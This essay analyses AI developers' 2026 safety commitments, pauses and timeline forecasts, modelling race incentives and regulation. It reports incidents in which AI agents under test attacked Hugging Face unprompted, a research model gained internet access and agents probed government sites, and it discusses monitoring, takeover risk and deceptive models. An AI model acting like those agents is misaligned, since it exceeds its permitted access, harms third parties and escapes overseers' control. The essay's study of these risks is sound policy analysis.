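The framework also says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI argues that a careless rival raises the danger whatever OpenAI does, which limits what its own safeguards can achieve. This clause is much like the modelled pledges that lapse when a rival refuses to join, except that OpenAI promises to remain more careful than the rival. If every developer adopted such a clause, one careless company could still lead the others to lower their safeguards most of the way to its own level.

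Other parts of the 2025 update were stricter. OpenAI began to track AI's ability to improve itself as a separate danger. It set a "critical" level at which AI fully automates AI research. One sign of this would be several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. However, the stricter rules applied to capabilities that OpenAI did not yet have.

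Anthropic made the clearest retreat. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe.

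Anthropic could have made that argument in 2023, since it applies however close AI supremacy is. The expected date may still explain why the company acted on it in 2026. A company gives up nothing by promising to pause while dangerous models are years away, but the promise becomes hard to keep when the next training run might trigger a pause. Promises made early in a race are therefore poor evidence of how a company will behave near the end.

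### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Leike, who was by then at Anthropic. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

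The signers asked for the ability to slow down but did not promise to use it. The pressure they described closely matches the dilemma in the race models. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is useful testimony from inside the companies, though people who think coordination is necessary are more likely to sign a call for it.

Within weeks, OpenAI did slow down unilaterally, if only for a short time.

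### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both events as its reasons for slowing down.

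For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research computers and extend its monitoring. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

OpenAI reported great costs and delays to its research. Monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. According to the announcement, before the attack OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

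In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it would halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have such capabilities. It kept many tasks involving Astra on hold but continued some training under stricter controls, and by 11 September it had released the model. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how good the new safeguards were, which OpenAI itself judged.

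On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that agents had probed government sites, and counted the pause as the company's second in three months.

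During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI described this as an aspiration because each new level of capability makes AI models harder to assess.

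### Anthropic changes its position

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause as long as the safeguards described in the report held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI progress for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he urged every developer to act as if it had been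 responsible for the attack.

Amodei set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, democratic countries and their AI companies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to just the first step, which is the only one a company can take alone.

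Amodei also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. He said models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Others have justified hurrying on the grounds that safety research needs capable systems, but Amodei used the same argument to justify slowing down once those systems exist.

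On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects such as alignment.

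Anthropic slowed down nine months after it withdrew its commitments to do so, which was the opposite of what its formal policies suggested.

### Promises to the White House and proposed limits

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

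The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published the dates listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | The appointment of an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
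| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | If possible, a compliance review by an independent committee of its board |

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, so LawAI's objection that certifiers have a financial reason to go easy on their clients applies here. None of the five promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms become safer only by waiting, such promises would help mainly if the auditors could also tell rivals how advanced each company's unreleased AI was.

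Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did propose that AI developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They made the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards before passing each one, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

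The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same. But the limits depend on an agreement that does not exist. The idea fits their position in 2023, when, according to The Decoder, they and Ilya Sutskever wanted strict oversight only for systems far more powerful than any then in use, so their views may have changed less than the technology has.

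### How much time the restraint buys

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario supplied figures for the takeoff model, has used its own model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

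Two to three days is 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. The delay achieves so little in the model because Anthropic has postponed one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods and use them when the run begins.

Anthropic is also trying a waiting period of 14 days, during which it won't use a new frontier model to make its successors more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project expects these measures to do more than the delay:

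| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Each new model's waiting period interrupts the process by which models help build their successors. The longer period would have these effects only if companies applied it to every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

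These estimates measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic might make its next model considerably safer in six weeks, for instance by preventing its theft, without changing that date much. In December 2026 nobody could check this, because the company had not yet begun to train the model.

The delay may also set Anthropic back more than it slows the field. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it if its rivals carried on. In the takeoff model, too, a single lab that slows to the common pace achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule would.

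OpenAI's pauses were shorter still. Its two complete stops lasted 14 and 11 days, although its largest planned run was on hold for longer.

### The argument over a full pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

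Lifland disagrees most about how long safety will take. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international deal.

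Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies slowed down alone, they could lose their whole lead before gaining that time. He proposes to keep restricting exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. This could work if the restrictions widened the lead or if China agreed to slow down, but an AI company can't control either.

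Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a permanent pause by one side, but a weaker one to this plan because it allows for a restart. The plan's main risk is that China might use the talks to catch up.

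Both men are making judgements about research that nobody has done yet. If a year or two of work on current models would be enough, Amodei's approach might keep most of the benefits of AI at an acceptable risk. But if the research would take ten years, six-week delays are far too short to matter unless they lead to something larger.

Amodei believes they can, and describes a "race to the top" in which one company's good practices spread to the others. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field.

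In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this is a good bargain. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, while the safety standard it offers them is still badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can influence its rivals without being in first place. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence.

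### Whose interests a slower race would serve

Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit itself. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha describes a familiar version of the charge, that Amodei frightens the public to protect his market position or slow his competitors. The blogger rejects it and believes Amodei feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming.

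Established companies could gain from the rules they propose. A large company can spread the cost of audits and resident evaluators over far more sales than a new one can. A shared limit on the pace of development would also make it harder for anyone to overtake the leaders.

But Anthropic delayed its own model before any rule forced its rivals to do the same, which is an unusual way to protect a market position. The signers of the July statement also included the heads of research at younger rivals, such as John Schulman of Thinking Machines. In the models of pacing, firms keep to a slower speed because it is in their interest, so a selfish motive would not make the proposals harmful. It would still be a good reason to check whether a particular rule makes AI safer or only keeps competitors out.

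OpenAI had another reason to find a pause attractive, since less training would have freed computers for paying customers. At a staff meeting in September, when Altman discussed a joint pause with rival companies, heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI short of computing power. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The meeting also followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, so the shortage need not have been the main reason.

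### What else changed besides the date

Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years, AI models went from hardly being able to write one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. This progress shortens the expected time to supremacy but also makes an accident look more dangerous, and these two effects may push developers' behaviour in opposite directions.

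Some of the later caution may also have been compliance with new laws. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices matched new requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares on the stock market, where a reputation for either recklessness or slowness might put off investors.

Han's model compares the prize per round with the income per round, so growing sales make it hard to say how near AI supremacy became in the model's terms. If the number of rounds left falls from 100 to 50, the prize per round doubles, but if companies' income per round also doubles, the ratio stays the same. Leading developers earned far more in 2026 than in 2023, and they may also have expected a larger prize. Without figures for both income and the expected prize, nobody can tell how much the incentive to cut corners grew.

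The evidence is also uneven, because the public learned of OpenAI's shorter tests from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper, while the companies announced their pauses themselves. Developers have good reason to publicise their restraint and keep quiet about tests they skipped, so they may have loosened their safety practices in late 2026 more than outsiders know.

With those reservations, the main events fit two opposing explanations. Developers may act less safely when they expect AI supremacy soon, or they may become more careful when they can see the danger.

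| Event | Better fit | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens its tests | Near prize | Automated tests may do the same work faster |
| OpenAI allows itself to respond to careless rivals | Near prize | One company's safeguards may achieve little if a rival has none |
| Anthropic drops its commitments to pause | Near prize | A pause by one company may achieve little at any distance |
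| OpenAI pauses twice | Visible danger | Its research computers needed repairs in any case |
| Amodei calls for slower progress | Visible danger | Common limits could also protect Anthropic's position |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Visible danger | The company may want to look responsible before selling shares |
| Six companies accept deadlines for audits | Neither | The White House asked them to |

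Amodei's September essay complicates the first explanation. One of his two reasons for slowing down was that AI was improving so quickly, so nearing the finish itself made him more cautious. Developers in Han's model can't react this way, because their risk of a setback doesn't depend on how fast the field is moving. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to have had the same fear but couldn't act on it alone. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hoped in September that the industry would slow down, while his company reported that AI was speeding up its own work.

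The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were in the same race and had similar reasons to expect it to end soon. OpenAI, whose agents had just attacked another company, slowed down, while Anthropic said it had no need to. This suggests that the incident mattered more than the expected date. The comparison covers only two companies, and OpenAI also had a model that might have crossed the company's own danger threshold. But if developers hold back mainly because of dangers they have recently seen, a year without a serious incident could weaken their restraint even as supremacy came closer.

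## Forecasts, surveys and policy under an uncertain date

Han and colleagues' advice depends on whether AI supremacy is near or distant, so a regulator who follows it has to judge how much longer the race will last. Forecasters have never agreed on this, and in November 2026 several of them moved their predicted dates much earlier.

### What forecasters expect

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is the evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggested could follow companies' internal progress. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's released and unreleased models, training computers, staffing data and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 people.

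*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimated factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

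Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. Competition therefore makes it harder for outsiders to learn how close the race is to ending.

METR measured the current pace of progress and did not predict a date, though it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

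Five days later, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's measurement to forecast when two kinds of AI will arrive. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

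All the authors think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

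| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's forecasting model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

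The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data about a single company. The February date also depends on a model that had forecast poorly. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group kept only the few runs that fitted, but the model may be wrong in other ways too. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why it failed.

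Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Later in November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as only a possibility.

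Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates, but they are older. The most recent large one cited in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* took place in 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that, within 23 years, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave the same chance of automating every occupation within 92 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no firm view of either.

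Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give the 2023 survey less weight, though a good record over 18 months doesn't show that someone can forecast when the race will end.

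### Planning for a broad spread of dates

Forecasters also change their minds often. Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* originally gave 2027 as the median date for AGI. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the date to the end of 2029 because AI had affected the world less than expected. In November he moved it back to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Their large revision came less than three months later. A regulator who rewrote the rules after each of these updates would have had no settled policy.

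Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates rather than choose between an early one and a late one. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many are very unsure themselves. Before the November update, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could seize control of the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

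Ord wrote before METR's report, so his estimated dates may now be too late. His argument for a range of dates is less affected. If the AI Futures Project is right that top-expert-dominating AI has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, the chance that it arrives later is also 35 to 65 per cent.

Ord expects officials to make two mistakes when the range of possible dates is this wide. First, they may pick whichever date suits them, since the evidence does not rule it out. He compares such officials to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Second, they may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which he thinks is unlikely to happen until it is too late for anything but a blunt response.

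He would hedge by giving early dates more weight than their probability alone justifies. But he thinks that people who work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value.

### Fast progress with slow effects

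Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the pace of technological progress will. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such bottlenecks as fixed, and want research on how to make drug testing faster.

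Much of this is compatible with an early date for a superhuman AI researcher, because a company could automate its own research long before hospitals and courts changed how they work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI smarter than the greatest human experts in most fields will arrive less than four years after AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge work. It expects the more powerful AI to arrive before the earlier kind has finished spreading.

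The main disagreement is about whether AI can take over research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. METR's estimate mainly concerns well-defined tasks, so it does not show whether the same acceleration extends to deciding which questions are worth asking. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on the acceleration extending that far, because a company would not dismiss its human researchers while AI lacked that judgement. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

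### Why a date does not settle the regime

Even with a reliable date, a regulator could not tell which regime applies without knowing how the prize per round compares with the income from a round. As an illustration, suppose that a round lasts a month and that two equally large developers each have monthly revenue of $5 billion, for a market total of $10 billion. The table keeps the speed advantage and the relative cost of precautions from the earlier example, and assumes that nobody detects unsafe work and that retaliation carries its own risk.

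| Months left | Prize | Prize per month ÷ market income per month | Setback probabilities in the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $1 trillion | 8.3 | 0.35–0.77 |
| 12 | $100 billion | 0.83 | 0.41–0.72 |
| 120 | $10 trillion | 8.3 | 0.35–0.77 |
| 120 | $1 trillion | 0.83 | 0.41–0.72 |
| 120 | $100 billion | 0.083 | 0.48–0.58 |

A one-year race for $100 billion gives developers the same incentives as a ten-year race for $1 trillion. Two forecasters could therefore recommend the same policy despite disagreeing by nine years about the date, or recommend different policies even if they disagree only about the prize.

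If hospitals, firms and governments adopt AI slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, a company that finishes a few months late can still win most of those customers, so being first is worth less. But if the first company's AI could disable its rivals or give one state a military advantage, slow adoption elsewhere would hardly reduce the value of being first.

Income is also growing fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put revenue growth at three to four times a year for OpenAI and ten times for Anthropic. If the market in the illustration grew tenfold over the next 12 months, monthly income would average about $39 billion, and the ratio in the first row would fall from 8.3 to 2.1. The prize might grow too, since investors who see sales rise tenfold will probably expect more from winning. Revenue also overstates what developers earn, because they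 spend heavily on computing power. Subtracting that spending would make every race in the table look nearer.

### What to do now

Jurkovic expects superintelligence in about early 2028 if nobody intervenes. The leading company might not solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, and Jurkovic argues that in many such cases only aggressive pacing or a pause within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. People without technical skills should therefore concentrate on three routes:

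- persuading AI companies to slow down without government involvement
- lobbying California for a law or executive order that imposes a slowdown
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, if an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face occurs within six months

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently slowed some of their own work, which gives the first route some support, but neither has accepted anything close to what Jurkovic has in mind.

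Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand harm from AI that people misuse or fail to control. They consider this resilience the most neglected defence and expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on aligning each model or keeping it from people who would misuse it. But resilience takes years to build, and little of it will be ready in time if Jurkovic is right about 2028.

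A related question is whether a given effort achieves more, or has higher "leverage", if AI arrives early or late. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for the full automation of AI research. If the date is early, fewer people will be working on the problem and the risk that AI takes control is greater, so each person may be able to reduce the risk by more. A later date leaves time to train researchers, raise money and learn what works.

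Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. It judges that this future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AI supremacy arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition could concentrate power in very few hands. It also judges that arrival in 2035 would make the future 55 to 90 per cent more valuable than arrival in 2045, because authoritarian states may have more influence by then. These percentages are judgements about politics decades away, and a reader with different political expectations could rank the dates the other way.

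By Forethought's figures, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may be able to achieve that larger reduction in the 2027 case. Donors probably can't, because new projects need time before they can use large sums, so money does more good if the date is later. Work to improve the future that follows if humanity avoids a takeover has the most leverage when AI is more than ten years away.

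Leverage at each date still has to be multiplied by that date's probability. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk by 1.2 points in 2027 or 1 point in 2035, and the later future is worth 40 per cent more. If the dates are equally likely, preparing for 2035 is better, by 1.4 to 1.2. If 2027 is twice as likely, preparing for 2027 is better, by 2.4 to 1.4. The November forecasts can therefore change which date people should prepare for, even if estimates of leverage stay the same.

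Some measures make sense to both camps even if their expected dates are wrong. Jurkovic wants outsiders to measure AI progress, the automation of research and how companies divide their computing power. Kapoor and colleagues want frequent tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, for early warning if it can. These measurements would show whether AI progress had stalled, making a pause unnecessary, or sped up so much that institutional reform would come too late.

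They disagree more about a pause, though not completely. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object when the goal becomes preserving the status quo. They would probably find a slowdown with an end date easier to accept than an open-ended one. Someone who shares Jurkovic's view would lose little by also supporting resilience, since defences against engineered pandemics or cyberattacks are useful no matter when superintelligence arrives.

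An all-out campaign for a pause is risky if AI supremacy is far off. Ord warns that if years pass without dramatic change, the public may dismiss the people who predicted it, leaving them with less influence when the danger comes. Forethought is less worried about early preparation, because a research community built for a short timeline can move on to other problems.

### Choosing without knowing the regime

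A regulator who does not know whether the race will be short or long can compare the losses from each mistake. The following table uses invented numbers, where a higher number means a greater loss to society. In a short race, limits on AI development prevent most of the harm. In a long race, the limits are unnecessary and cause a loss of 3 a year until the regulator notices and lifts them after two years.

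| | The race is short | The race is long |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits now** | 10 | 6 |
| **Light rules** | 40 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the race is short, the expected loss is 10p + 6(1 − p) with limits and 40p with light rules. Limits are better when p exceeds one in six, or about 17 per cent. In general, they are better when

p > D / (D + L),

where D is the extra loss from limits in a long race (here 6) and L is the extra loss from light rules in a short one (here 30). The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

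| Assumption changed | Limits are better if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Resilience reduces the loss from light rules in a short race from 40 to 25 | 29% |
| Unnecessary limits last ten years instead of two | 50% |
| Limits barely work, so the loss in a short race is 35 instead of 10 | 55% |
| Limits backfire, so the loss in a short race is 45 | Never |

The last row is a real possibility, as Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. This could happen if, for example, careful developers stop while careless ones continue.

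If an early arrival date meant a short race, Ord's estimate of one in five and the AI Futures Project's range of 35 to 65 per cent would both justify limits under the original assumptions. If unnecessary limits lasted ten years, Ord's estimate would not justify them, and only the upper part of the AI Futures Project's range would. A regulator may therefore learn more from working out how quickly it could lift a mistaken rule than from another forecast.

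Han and colleagues' payoffs give a much lower threshold. With a setback probability of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1, failing to enforce safety in their near race lowers each developer's payoff by 4.8 per round, while needless enforcement in their distant race lowers it by at most 0.19. If the regulator can lift the rule once it learns that the race is distant, enforcement is better whenever the chance of a near race exceeds 4 per cent. However, this calculation includes only developers' payoffs and assumes that the regulator can make everyone comply.

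A regulator could also pass the law and set up the monitoring in advance, but impose limits only if AI research accelerates past an agreed point. Suppose this leads to a loss of 1 in a long race and, because the limits start late, a loss of 20 in a short one. This policy is then the best of the three if the chance of a short race is between 5 and 33 per cent. Above that range, imposing limits at once is better.

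Preparation works only if the warning comes in time. METR judged that Anthropic's models of 15 July might have crossed an early warning threshold, and published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later. If a race had a year left on 15 July, a regulator waiting for that judgement would have lost nearly a third of the time.
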